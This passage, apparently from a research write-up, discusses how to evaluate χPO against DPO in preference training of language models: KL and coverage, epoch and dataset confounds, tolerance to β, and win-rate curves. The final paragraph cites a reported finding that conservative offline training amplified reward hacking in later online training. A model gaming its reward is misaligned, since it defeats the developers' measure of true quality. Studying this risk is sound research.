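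Plotting win rate against KL shows the win rate each method achieves at a given distance from the reference policy. Both measurements should use ordinary random samples. Two policies with the same KL divergence can still have very different coverage coefficients. A policy that samples only from the best tenth of the reference policy's responses has a KL divergence of 2.3 and a coverage coefficient of 10. Another policy might give 20% of its probability to one response that the reference policy produces about once in 1.2 million samples, and otherwise follow the reference policy. Its KL divergence is also 2.3, but its coverage coefficient is about 49,000. Reporting the upper percentiles of the log ratio would reveal the difference and show whether χPO avoids the second kind of departure, which it is meant to prevent.

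Experiments should vary the number of epochs and the size of the dataset separately. Four epochs on 23,225 pairs take as many updates as one epoch on 92,900, so comparing these two runs isolates the effect of repeating the labels. The theory predicts that pessimism helps most when comparisons are scarce. If β is retuned at each dataset size and χPO's lead still doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, something other than pessimism is probably responsible for the lead.

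A developer who uses the outer clip for χPO should also run DPO with the same clip. Otherwise an improvement from clipping could look like an improvement from chi-squared regularization.

### A better peak or greater tolerance

χPO has a better peak if it wins after each method has had its own best parameters and best checkpoint, on prompts and seeds that played no part in choosing them. A lead at a shared β doesn't show this, and neither does a lead at the final checkpoint of a long run, because a DPO user could have stopped earlier. The two-epoch result illustrates the point. χPO beats DPO by 5.8 points at the end of that run, but it beats the one-epoch DPO model by only 0.3 points.

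If χPO and DPO have equal best scores but χPO loses less when β or the training length is poorly chosen, its advantage is tolerance of poor settings. In the original table, five of χPO's six scores are within six points of its best, compared with two of six for DPO. These counts depend heavily on which settings were tested. Half of them use a β of 0.005, which is a poor choice for DPO, and testing more large values of β could change the counts.

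A clean test of tolerance to β and training length would also hold α and γ fixed. Four of the six χPO results used α = 1/4 and γ = 0.1. They range from 48.0% to 52.8%, while DPO's range from 0.5% to 38.0% at the same β and training lengths, which is good evidence of tolerance. But the two best χPO results used other values of α and γ, and there is no published score for α = 1/4 and γ = 0.1 at the standard setting. A developer can't tell from the table whether one configuration gives both this tolerance and the 56% win rate.

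The curves of win rate against KL divergence help explain either result. If both methods follow the same curve and χPO stops at a smaller KL divergence, the new penalty has the same effect as a larger β or earlier stopping. Gao and colleagues found roughly this when they added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. If χPO's curve is higher at the same KL divergence, the shape of the penalty matters. Even then, DPO might reach an equally high maximum win rate at a different KL divergence, in which case a developer who tunes both methods would gain no quality by choosing χPO.

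Tolerance can still be valuable when true quality is expensive to measure. Suppose a developer has settled on β = 0.05 but can't choose between one, two and four epochs. Picking one at random gives an average win rate of 53.5% with χPO and 48.0% with DPO, based on the table. If the developer has enough judgments to find the best stopping point, the difference falls to 0.7 points. Laidlaw and colleagues reported a similar pattern with explicit reward models.

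Developers who plan further training should repeat the comparison after the next stage. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), a workshop paper on reasoning models, reports that conservative offline training amplified reward hacking when the models later adapted online. It argues for calibrating conservatism rather than maximizing it. A χPO model could therefore be a worse starting point for online training than a DPO model that scored equally well after offline training.
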